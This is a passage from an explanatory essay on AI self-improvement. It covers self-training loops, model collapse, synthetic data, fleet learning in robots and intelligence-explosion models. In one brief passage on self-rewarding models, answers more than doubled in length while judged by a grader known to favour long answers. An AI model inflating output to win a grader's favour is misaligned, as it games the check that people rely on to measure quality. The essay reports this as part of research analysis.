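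Self-play can also leave gaps in a system's skill, even with a perfect judge, because the judge scores only the games that are played. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to find weaknesses in KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned largely through self-play. The new program beat KataGo in more than 97 percent of their games, though it was a poor Go player in general. KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but evidently those games included too few of the strange positions that this opponent set up.

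### Filtering a model's own answers

Most tasks for language models have no fixed rules for checking every answer, so researchers began with questions that people had already answered. STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, had a model write out its reasoning for each question. If the final answer was correct, the reasoning went into the training set. If not, the model received the correct answer and tried to write reasoning that led to it. The researchers then trained the original model on the collected reasoning and repeated the process. On a test of common-sense questions, a model with 6 billion weights scored 72.5 percent, about the same as a model 30 times larger trained on the answers alone.

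The known answers are the outside signal here. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *J-Zero* that methods of this kind are limited by the labels people provide. The filter also checked only the final answer. Each common-sense question had five options, so a fifth of random guesses would pass, whatever reasoning came with them.

How much this matters depends on both the checker and the model. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers are right and all of these pass. A checker that also passes 5 percent of the wrong ones lets through 3.5 wrong answers for every 30 right ones, so the training set is about 90 percent correct. A checker that passes 40 percent of the wrong ones lets through 28, and the set is only about 52 percent correct. If $a$ is the share of answers that are right and $f$ the share of wrong answers that pass, the correct share of the training set is

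$$\frac{a}{a + f(1-a)}$$

| Answers right before filtering | Checker passes 5% of wrong answers | Checker passes 40% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% correct | 52% correct |
| 10% | 69% correct | 22% correct |
| 1% | 17% correct | 2% correct |

The bottom row shows a difficulty for self-improvement. New abilities would have to come from problems that the model almost never solves, and on those problems even a good checker produces a training set of mostly wrong answers.

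Whether repetition helps depends on why the checker makes mistakes. Suppose each new model answers exactly as well as the data it trained on. If the weaker checker lets wrong answers through at random, the share of right answers rises from 30 to 52 percent, then to 73 and 87. If it instead always passes the same kinds of mistake, such as confident answers with a faulty last step, every wrong answer left after one round is of a kind that passes, so the checker removes nothing more and the share stays at 52 percent. Li and colleagues draw the same distinction between random errors in a signal, which tend to cancel out over many updates, and a consistent bias, which builds up.

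The survey by Chen and two co-authors ranks signals from strongest to weakest, starting with formal proof checkers and ending with a model's opinion of its own work. The gains researchers have demonstrated follow roughly the same order. The survey reports that models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

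A filter can only pass answers that the model produces. Reinforcement learning with a checker has the same limit because it needs at least some successes to reward. Researchers therefore disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by allowing many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt, the trained models did better than the base models they started from. With dozens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems.

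A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. The base model solves one problem 20 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time. Training raises the success rate on the first problem to 80 percent but lowers it to zero on the second.

| | Average success, one attempt | Average success, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 40% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once. But it no longer produces the rare attempts that solved the second problem, and another round of self-training would have needed those attempts.

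Evidence in Yang's thesis fits this view. After a model with 32 billion weights trained for 26 minutes on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 26.7 to 50 percent, even though about half the answers in the training set were wrong. Yang concludes that the ability to reason was already in the weights and that the examples only brought it out. However, the worked reasoning in the examples came from a Google model, so this was not self-improvement. Another experiment in the thesis applied reinforcement learning to research ideas, with rewards based on automatically running each idea as an experiment. The average reward rose during training, but the highest reward did not.

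Wen and colleagues (2025) dispute the test itself, because a base model with hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. They used another model to check the reasoning, and when they counted only right answers that passed this check, the trained models stayed ahead. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had, and the largest gains came where the base model had been weakest. On other tasks, longer training added little, or the score over many attempts fell.

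The disagreement is partly about what it means for an ability to be "already present." If training raises a model's success rate on a proof from one in a million attempts to one in two, the model had the ability before, but it was of little practical use. The mathematics that Genewein and colleagues list among recent AI results, including hundreds of manuscripts from a single batch, many with machine-checked proofs, goes beyond repeating known answers. But these results don't settle the dispute, because a system can find a new proof with old abilities by making many attempts and keeping the one that passes the checker. The best reading of the smaller experiments is that reinforcement learning can add abilities, given enough varied problems and training, but often narrows what a model does instead.

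### What happens without a filter

In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), published in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues used no checker. They trained a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles and had it generate an artificial data set of the same size. The next model trained on that set and generated another, and so on. The texts got steadily worse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10 percent of the original articles in each generation's training data, the decline was much milder.

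When models train on text generated by earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain kind of church tower. If a model writes 1,000 texts, each with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of mentioning the tower, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them does. The next model's training data then contains no mention of the tower, and nothing later in the loop can bring it back.

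Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that people do not usually delete the original data. They compared replacing the data with each new generation's output and adding that output to all the earlier data, including the human text. For linear regression, a simple model, they worked out the error exactly. It grows in proportion to the number of generations when data is replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 (π²/6) times the first generation's error when data accumulates, however long the process runs. Experiments with language models, molecules and images gave the same pattern.

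Keeping the original data therefore prevents collapse, at least in these settings. It doesn't improve the model, because the error stops growing but remains larger than in the first generation.

Models that judge text can degrade in the same way as models that write it. Li and colleagues trained a model to decide whether answers met criteria that it had to infer from the conversation, then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. It accepted fewer of the same answers in each round until it rejected almost all of them, though each set of criticisms looked reasonable on its own.

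### Getting more out of a fixed library

Yang's thesis takes a middle course, using no outside checker but keeping the original data. Its first method, EntiGraph, helps a model learn from a small collection of documents. It lists the people, places and ideas in each document and has a language model write about how they relate. From 265 articles and books, it produced 455 million tokens of new text. A model with 8 billion weights answered questions about the originals more accurately as the amount of new text grew, and each doubling of the text raised accuracy by about the same number of points. The mathematical analysis predicts that accuracy will eventually plateau, because a document contains only so many relations to write out.

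GPT-4, a stronger model than the one in training, wrote most of that text. A rerun with a much weaker writer gave lower scores but the same upward slope. In the second method, Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, Yang ruled out help from any stronger language model. It has three steps:

1. Search a large collection for pairs of related documents, such as a paper on an algorithm and a program that implements it.
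2. Train a model to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
3. Have that model write new documents from the whole collection, and train a fresh model on the old and new text together.

Ordinary training treats every document as separate, so it misses the connections between them. The method uses computation to make those connections explicit, much as multiplying 37 by 43 makes their product explicit. For example, the writer model produced an essay on espresso machines from a guide to coffee houses in San Diego.

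Yang compared it with two alternatives, repeating the real text 20 times and training on roughly ten to twenty times as much real text. The scores are average accuracy on six sets of questions:

| Model and training length | Repeated text (%) | Gain from self-written text (points) | Gain from far more real text (points) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, 200 billion tokens | 47.7 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 42% |
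| 3 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | 55.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 49% |
| 6 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | 58.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 58% |

This is good evidence that a model can gain from text derived from its own training data. The gain is smaller on a more basic measure, predicting unseen web text, where self-written documents gave the largest model less than a third of the benefit of more real text. The comparison holds the number of training tokens equal but does not count the computing needed to train the model that writes the documents and to run it. In the smallest run, 15.1 percent of the self-written documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8 percent of real ones. The rate for self-written documents fell to 6.5 percent in the largest run.

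The procedure also runs only once. The better model does not write a library for its successor, so the experiment does not test whether a second round would help.

### Models that set their own problems

Several newer systems run for many rounds and generate the problems as well as the answers. Ren and colleagues sort methods for improving a model by the source of the training signal, which may be the model's own demonstrations, its own evaluations or experience from outside.

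Absolute Zero (Zhao et al., 2025) trains a model using feedback from a program that runs code. The model writes small coding problems and tries to solve them. Each problem requires it to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The model gets no reward for writing a problem that it always or never solves, and otherwise gets more reward for harder problems. A model with 7 billion weights gained about 10 points on average across coding and mathematics tests without using any human-written problems in this training, though it had already trained on a great deal of human text.

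An essay or a piece of advice cannot be checked by running it, as code can. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had a model score its own answers, then trained it to prefer those with high scores. Over three rounds, the share of comparisons it won against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9 to 20.4 percent. Its answers also more than doubled in length, and the automatic grader used for the comparisons is known to favour long answers.

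R-Zero, a system for mathematics, samples many answers to each question it sets itself and treats the most common answer as correct. This can raise performance without any outside signal. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60 percent of the time, the majority of 101 attempts is right about 98 percent of the time. Training on the majority answer makes single attempts nearly as accurate as the vote. But if the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is almost always wrong, and training reinforces the mistake. In both cases the attempts soon agree, so the model has nothing more to learn from that question.

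### How many rounds do the gains last?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a model with 4 billion weights. Accuracy peaked in round 4, then held roughly level until it began to decline in round 9.

They also found a way to predict this. After each round, they trained a small model on the previous round's questions and answers, then measured how much harder the new ones were for it to predict. If the new text is no harder, it probably contains little that is new. The difference reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked and six rounds before it began to decline. Gibberish would also be hard to predict, so a large difference would not prove that a round contained anything worth learning.

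Most other recent experiments report gains that fade within two to six rounds. In *π-Play* (2026), which trains models to search for information and reason about it, improvement mostly stopped after the second round. *FormulaSPIN* (2026), which covers spreadsheet formula generation, reports a useful limit of three or four rounds. By its sixth round, *SCOPE* (2026) had raised its average score on open-ended tasks from 37.7 to 44.8, but the gain per round had shrunk from 2.0 points to 0.4. *RemoteZero* (2026), a system for geospatial reasoning, levelled off at around six rounds on a fixed pool of data but kept improving when the pool was repeatedly doubled.

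Chu and colleagues got the longest run of gains among these systems by training the judge too. Their system, J-Zero, has a challenger that sets tasks, a solver that answers them and a judge that scores the answers. To avoid training the judge on its own scores, they gave it pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer should be better than the challenger's, because only the solver is trained to answer well. In the other, an answer built up from subtasks should be better than one written in a single pass.

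The second assumption was wrong at first. In the first round, the built-up answer won only 21.1 percent of an outside model's comparisons. It won more than half from the fourth round on, and later roughly 70 to 80 percent. The first kind of pair was reliable from the start.

J-Zero improved in all ten rounds tested. Its score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks. In the same study, R-Zero peaked at round 2, not round 4, which shows how much the number of rounds before a peak depends on the tests and settings. The length of a round is also arbitrary. In J-Zero, a round is only 15 training steps for the solver, so ten rounds are 150 steps.

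With a judge that never changed, J-Zero stopped improving after about three rounds, but it achieved over 80 percent of the full gain on checkable tasks and 60 percent on open-ended ones. That judge was an existing model with 8 billion weights, twice as many as the model in training, and its makers had already taught it which answers people prefer. "Zero data" here means only that nobody adds tasks or labels once the loop begins. Much of the solver's gain may have come from the judge's earlier training.

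These round counts don't show whether a better model is also better at producing data for its successor. Schröder (2026) tested this directly in *The Frontier Must Grow*. A model with 4 billion weights wrote short programs in the language Lua and predicted what each would print. Schröder ran each program to get the correct output, and added the program and its output to the training set if at least one of the model's four predictions was wrong. Each round trained a fresh copy of the original model on all the data collected so far, and that copy wrote the next batch of programs.

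Schröder ran the procedure four times, with three rounds each. On a new exam of 2,340 programs, average accuracy rose from 8.3 percent to 8.7, then 13.8, then 16.7. This missed the target he had registered in advance, because the first round added almost nothing. As a control, he had the original model write and select all 2,100 training programs. That version scored 14.6 percent, so most of the rise seems to have come from having more checked examples, whichever model wrote them. The remaining difference of 2.1 points was inconclusive.

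The gain per added program also fell. The second round added 600 programs and 5.0 points, and the third added 1,200 programs and only 2.9 points. Useful problems became harder to find. In the first round, the model was wrong at least once on between 84 and 93 percent of the programs it tried to predict. By the third round, it was wrong at least once on only about half.

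## Could experience pooled across many copies cause a rapid rise?

Most systems that train on their own output stop improving after a few rounds. Gains from real work might last longer, because customers and machines keep producing facts the model doesn't have. Copies of a model would also have an advantage over human workers because they start with the same weights, so a weight change learned by one copy could in principle be applied to all of them.

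The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* that pooled experience could produce something like an intelligence explosion. In his scenario, copies of one model work throughout the economy, learn their jobs as people do and then "amalgamate their learnings", so that a single model in effect learns every job. He thinks this model might quickly become superintelligent even if nobody found a better algorithm. Unlike Good's ultraintelligent machine, it would not have to be able to design machines, only to learn.

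David Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, focus more on where the data comes from. They expect the data that agents gather by acting to far exceed the human data used in today's systems. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

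Silver and Sutton also argue that human judgment limits what a system can learn. If a rater scores an idea before anyone has tried it, the system gets no reward for good ideas that the rater fails to appreciate. They would rather reward consequences, such as a student's exam results or the measured strength of a new material. Their argument would apply to a single long-running agent, while Patel's depends on merging what thousands of agents learn.

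### Forty working years a day

Suppose 10,000 copies each work 8 hours a day. Together they gather 80,000 hours of experience every day, or 40 working years of 2,000 hours each. Ten thousand people would gather as much, but none of them could absorb what all the others had learned.

Pooling helps most with rare events. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours of work, almost half of employees will finish a 40-year career without encountering it. The copies will encounter it about four times a week between them.

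With common events, much of the experience is repetition. The ten-thousandth password reset teaches little that the first few didn't. Even cases that look new may be related, because the copies share the same blind spots and their customers read the same news. If $n$ observations each have correlation $\rho$ with all the others, then for estimating an average they are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

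independent observations. With 10,000 copies and a correlation of just 0.01, that is 99. By this measure the day's 40 working years shrink to about 0.4, and no number of extra copies could raise the effective total above 100. The right correlation depends on what the copies are trying to learn, but even a slight resemblance between cases can be expensive.

Returns may also diminish over time. Suppose each doubling of total experience brings the same gain in skill, as each doubling of synthetic text did in one of Yang's experiments. With a fixed number of copies, the second day doubles the total, the next doubling takes two days and the one after that takes four. The total doubles five times in the first 32 days, but the tenth doubling takes 512 days. Skill would rise rapidly and then slow, unless the number of copies kept growing.

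Delayed feedback is harder to overcome by adding copies. Patel notes that an agent may have to work at a computer for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the task correctly. Even so, 10,000 copies would return 40,000 results in an eight-hour day. If each project took six months, the same copies would return 10,000 results at the end and none before then. Each result may be a single judgment of thousands of decisions, with little indication of which ones mattered.

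Some lessons also build on earlier ones, so they have to be learned in successive rounds. Six-month projects allow only two rounds a year, however many copies take part, while Cursor's five-hour retraining cycle would allow about 1,750. Gradient Flow notes that in open-ended office work it may take months to see whether a change was an improvement. This delay is a difficulty for Silver and Sutton's proposal to learn from consequences rather than people's opinions, because consequences tend to arrive later. A student can rate a Spanish lesson as soon as it ends, but may not take the exam until months afterward.

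### Can the copies learn on the job?

Patel himself doubts they will soon. He compares current practice to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong, a method by which no child would learn to play, however good the notes. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

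Patel added in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies were spending heavily to train models in particular skills before release, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. That effort would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job. The spending is only indirect evidence that they are not, since a company with products to sell this year may train those skills anyway.

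Most deployed models still have fixed weights and keep what they learn in written notes. Notes are easy to pool because anyone can copy a file. But 10,000 copies would write a great deal of contradictory advice, and Patel's saxophone students struggled with a much shorter set of notes.

### How to merge what the copies learned

If the lessons are in the weights, there are two main ways to merge them. A company can collect everyone's data in one place and train a single model on it, as Cursor does. It can also leave the data where it is and merge the trained copies. The best-known method for this is federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published in 2016 with mobile phones in mind. Each round has five steps:

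1. A central server sends the current weights to a selection of devices.
2. Each device trains its copy for a while on its own data.
3. The device sends back the new weights but keeps the data.
4. The server averages the weights it receives, giving more influence to devices with more data.
5. The average becomes the starting point for the next round.

In symbols, the fourth step is

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w^{k}_{t+1}$$

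where $w^{k}_{t+1}$ is the set of weights from device $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples it trained on, and $n$ is the total across all $K$ devices.

Two thermostats with a step size of 0.05 both start with an estimate of 10 minutes per degree, in rooms that need 12. The first heats its room by 3 degrees on one morning, and its estimate moves to 10.9. The second does this on two mornings and moves to 11.4. The second counts double because it has twice the data, so the average is 11.2, and the first thermostat benefits from the second's mornings. If the second room needs 20 minutes per degree, its thermostat reaches 17.0 and the average is 14.9, which suits neither room.

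Averaging the weights of neural networks can fail even when all the copies have learned the same thing. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another could be trained to multiply by 4. One copy might learn weights of 1 and 4 and another 4 and 1, both of which are correct. The averaged weights are 2.5 and 2.5, so the merged network multiplies by 6.25.

This is less likely if the copies start from the same weights and merge often, before they drift far apart. But frequent merging requires more communication, and if every copy has to send its update before the next round can begin, the others must wait for the slowest. Training one model on all the data avoids averaging, but learning from one job can still overwrite what the model learned from another, as in catastrophic forgetting.

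### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Robots provide some of the clearest evidence that experience from real work can improve a model's weights. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a policy (a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements) partly on the policy's own attempts at folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

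People first label each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take control to correct the robot. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, which gives an estimate of whether each action helped. The policy then trains on both good and bad actions, each with a text label marking it as better or worse than expected. In use, the policy is given the "better" label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

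For T-shirts and shorts, the researchers collected 300 attempts on four robots in each of two rounds, without human corrections. The robots ended up folding 50 percent more items per hour. Box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections per round. Output there fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. On the hardest laundry task and on making espresso, the full method more than doubled output and roughly halved the failure rate compared with a policy that had not trained on the robots' own attempts.

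In each round, Amin and colleagues restarted training from the original pre-trained policy, using all the data collected so far, because they found that this helped to avoid drift. Experience therefore carried over between rounds through the data set rather than the weights.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which up to 96 two-armed robots of the same model shared one policy for each task. People trained the first version of each policy with demonstrations and corrections. After that, they only labelled attempts as successes or failures, reset the scene and watched for safety.

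The training method imitates successful attempts and uses failures to decide which parts of them to study. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of its cameras and joint positions from shortly before the end. It searches for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet, and training then uses those passages more often. In the longest task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, the results were:

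| Policy | Success in 120 trials (%) |
|---|---|
| Before fleet learning | 79.2 |
| 16 robots, all successful experience sampled equally | 64.2 |
| 16 robots, passages chosen by failures | 86.7 |
| 96 robots, passages chosen by failures | 98.3 |

Two robots that had contributed no training data performed these trials. Increasing the number of robots from 16 to 96 cut the failures from 16 to 2. People controlling the robots remotely succeeded 75 percent of the time, though they would presumably have done better with their own hands.

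The 64.2 percent result is a reason to doubt the simplest version of Patel's argument, because the policy got worse when 16 robots pooled their successes. With eight robots, even the full method left the policy below its starting point. Updating the robots' policy more often didn't necessarily help either. With 16 robots, sending out a new version every 500 training steps gave 86.7 percent, but every 100 steps gave only 75 percent. Pooled experience helped only when there was enough of it and a good way to choose what to learn from.

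The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour for lunch, and produced 9,834 attempts in 660 robot-hours, or a third of a working year in one day. The researchers calculate that the fleet would have collected only 33 percent as many attempts if every robot had needed to finish an attempt before each update. A typical attempt took up 1.58 gigabytes, which suggests about 15 terabytes for the day.

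Each robot collected data for the same time regardless of fleet size, so larger fleets also collected more data. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a policy learns more from many robots than from one robot with the same total hours. This may not matter much for Patel's argument, since the attraction of a fleet is that it gathers those hours in a day.

### Would the lessons travel?

The test robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* were new to the policy, but they were the same model of robot as the others and performed the task it had practised. Each task had its own policy, so the experiment did not test whether practice at packing phones helps a robot assemble stools. In their main experiments, Amin and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each task, starting from a policy with broad earlier training. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet that gathers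 experience from diverse tasks to train one shared policy, combining stored data with new attempts and optional human corrections.

For Patel's model to become superintelligent, lessons from one job would have to help with others, including jobs that no copy has done. Otherwise, pooling would only combine many specialized skills. This could still change the economy a great deal, but copies would have to learn each new occupation by doing it.

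Customers also have to agree to the pooling. A hospital has duties of confidentiality, and a manufacturer may not want its rivals' copies to learn how it cut its waste. If only a quarter of customers agreed, 2,500 copies would still gather 10 working years of experience a day. But refusals would probably cluster in fields such as law and medicine, so the model would gain little experience in the fields where it is hardest to get from other sources.

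Federated averaging meets only part of this objection. The raw records stay with the customer, although weight updates can reveal some of their contents. The manufacturer's rivals would still benefit from what its copies learn, because the method is designed to share what each copy learns with all the others.

### Fast learning without recursion

Copies can improve by pooling experience without improving the method they learn by. The 96 robots got better at packing phones, but the search for similar moments, the rules for choosing examples and the training procedure stayed as people had written them. Han and colleagues similarly describe Physical Intelligence's method as using robot experience to update a policy. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents and recursive improvement as separate routes to superintelligence, though they say the two could happen together.

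Even a fixed improver produces a small feedback effect, because the method learns by imitating successes and a better policy produces more of them. In the phone task, successes rose from about 79 in every 100 attempts to 98. But failures, which direct the learning by showing which examples the robots need, fell from about 21 to 2, so the effect would tend to fade as the policy approached perfection.

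Pooling could become recursive if some of the copies did research on learning. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 copies do this work and find a better way to choose training examples, so that the model learns 10 percent more from each hour of experience. If the company adopts the method, the benefit is like adding 1,000 copies. This single improvement would lead to recursive gain if the merged model, having absorbed the 100 copies' experience, could find the next such method with less work.

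Copies in other jobs might contribute too. A model that learns to write more reliable software for a bank may also write more reliable training code. This depends on skills transferring between jobs, which the robot experiments did not test.

### Waiting for the world

Silver and Sutton expect experience to produce superhuman abilities, but they also suggest that it may put a "natural brake" on self-improvement. In their example, AI may help to design a new drug, but people still have to take it in trials, which cannot be finished overnight.

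Better thinking can reduce the number of trials a system needs. If each trial takes a year, needing two successive trials instead of eight saves six years. The system can also test several candidates at once, or use a model of the world to predict results and discard poor candidates. Silver and Sutton propose such models, but they want agents to keep correcting them against real observations. If a side effect takes a year to appear, a model might predict it sooner, but confirming the prediction still takes a year.

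Waiting for real-world results should slow learning most in medicine, farming and construction, where bodies, crops and buildings change at their own speed. It slows learning much less where a computer can run the whole test, as in mathematics and a good deal of programming. Much of AI research can also be tested this way, although a large training run can still take months.

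## When would self-improvement speed up instead of levelling off?

Waiting for results slows every round of improvement, but progress can still speed up if later rounds bring larger gains than earlier ones. This requires each gain to help research more than using up another easy idea hinders it. Samuel's checkers program, AlphaZero and most models that train on their own data did not meet this condition, and their gains shrank. The argument that machines could meet it goes back to I. J. Good.

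### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), Good claimed in only a few sentences that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke this reasoning into premises so that critics could see which one they had to deny. For machines that design AI, the argument needs four:

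1. Machines will match people at designing AI.
2. A machine that is better than people at designing AI will design one better than itself.
3. The same step will work for the new machine, and for many after it.
4. Nothing will stop the process early.

Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each later one, so his version doesn't need a sudden takeoff. Earlier writers made bolder predictions. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021.

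Roger Penrose argues that no computer can reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that Penrose still treats the brain as a physical mechanism, so people could in principle build a machine that works the same way. John Searle argues that a machine could behave exactly like a brain and still lack a mind. Even if he is right, a machine that produced better designs without understanding them would still start Good's chain.

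A more practical doubt is that designing AI takes several abilities, and a machine may match people at writing code long before it matches them at choosing what to try. People would then still have to make those choices, so the speed of the whole process would depend partly on them.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected to the claim about better designers in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings, because people get much of their ability from tools, other people and accumulated knowledge. A brilliant designer whose laboratory can run only ten experiments a month still gets only ten results a month. One reply is that a machine could improve its surroundings too, for instance by writing better testing software. Yudkowsky had defended the explosion in his 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", where he asked what returns a mind gets from using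 its work to build better minds. He pointed out that evolution had gone from brains like a chimpanzee's to ours without each gain taking longer than the last. This is evidence against steeply falling returns, but it comes from a single case, which involved brains rather than software.

Chalmers uses the word "defeaters" for things that could stop the process early, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. He admits that reasoning about AI alone cannot rule them out. But he doesn't count every cause of failure as a defeater, because the argument would then be true whatever happened. If good ideas run out, for example, Good's argument is wrong.

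### Do good ideas run out?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the assumption that self-improvement will keep producing fast gains. An intelligence explosion requires growth to stay fast while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, and fast growth often stops. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous model from 1960 it reached infinity by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

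Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. People catch the easy fish first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. For computing, he cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that chip capacity kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the research productivity behind those doublings fell 18-fold. Companies kept up the pace only by putting in far more labour and money.

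Progress would speed up if the supply of research grew faster than the amount each advance requires. Falling productivity shows that each advance needs more research than the last, but an AI system that improves may also supply more. This evidence is therefore too weak to support Thorstad's conclusion that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial".

### How long does each doubling take?

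A model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 makes the comparison exact. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, so that when $A$ doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research. Let $R$ be the amount of research going on. Then

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} \;\propto\; R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the annual percentage growth rate of $A$. The number $\lambda$ measures the yield of more research, and is usually below one because people or machines working in parallel duplicate some of each other's effort. The number $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

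If machines do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, the amount of research is proportional to $A$. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, so each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before.

When $A$ doubles, so does the amount of research. With $\lambda = 0.6$, this alone would raise the growth rate by 52 percent, but new ideas also become harder to find. If $\beta = 0.4$, that difficulty cuts the raised rate by 24 percent, which leaves it 15 percent higher than before $A$ doubled, and the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If $\beta = 0.9$, the cut is 46 percent, which leaves the growth rate 19 percent lower than before, and the next doubling takes 1.23 times as long.

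If the first doubling takes a year, the totals soon diverge:

| Doublings | Rise in efficiency | Years if λ−β = 0.2 | Years if λ−β = 0 | Years if λ−β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 3.9 | 5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 5.8 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 7.2 | 20 | 273 |
| All | no limit | 7.7 | never | never |

When $\lambda-\beta$ is 0.2, a millionfold rise (about twenty doublings) takes just over seven years, and all later doublings would happen within the following six months. When it is −0.3, progress never stops, but the twentieth doubling alone takes 52 years.

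Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast is an extreme case of the same formula, with $\lambda = 1$ and ideas that never get harder. In it, computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on, which fits infinitely many doublings into four years. He later marked the article as obsolete.

A graph of $A$ can mislead because it curves upwards in the slowing case too. Efficiency rises by one unit in the first year and by two units over the next 1.23 years, so the gain per year is still growing even though the percentage growth rate is falling.

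The total of 7.7 years can't be literally true. By the 44th doubling, each one would take less than a day, which is too short for a laboratory to train and test a new model. Chalmers points out that finite energy and the laws of physics also rule out infinite speed. The formula reaches infinity only because it treats $\lambda$ and $\beta$ as constants and leaves out everything else that could become scarce. We can use it to predict whether progress starts to accelerate, but not where the acceleration would end, though Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit.

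### How large are the returns?

Progress speeds up in this model if $\lambda/\beta$ is greater than one. Researchers can estimate this ratio from history. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, more research must have exactly offset the harder ideas, which means that

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research}}$$

In other words, the ratio counts how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research.

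In Thorstad's chip example, capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times. Research productivity fell 18-fold over that period, so keeping up a steady pace took 18 times as much research, or about four doublings. The ratio of capacity doublings to research doublings is about five, well above one. So if chips had been able to do their own research, their progress would have accelerated, even though ideas were getting much harder to find. In fact, chips needed people and factories to improve them. The ratio also may not last, since many forecasters think Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip capacity, will end this decade if it hasn't already.

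For software the numbers are closer to one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares his own estimate with earlier ones by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill:

| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several kinds | none given | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
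| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

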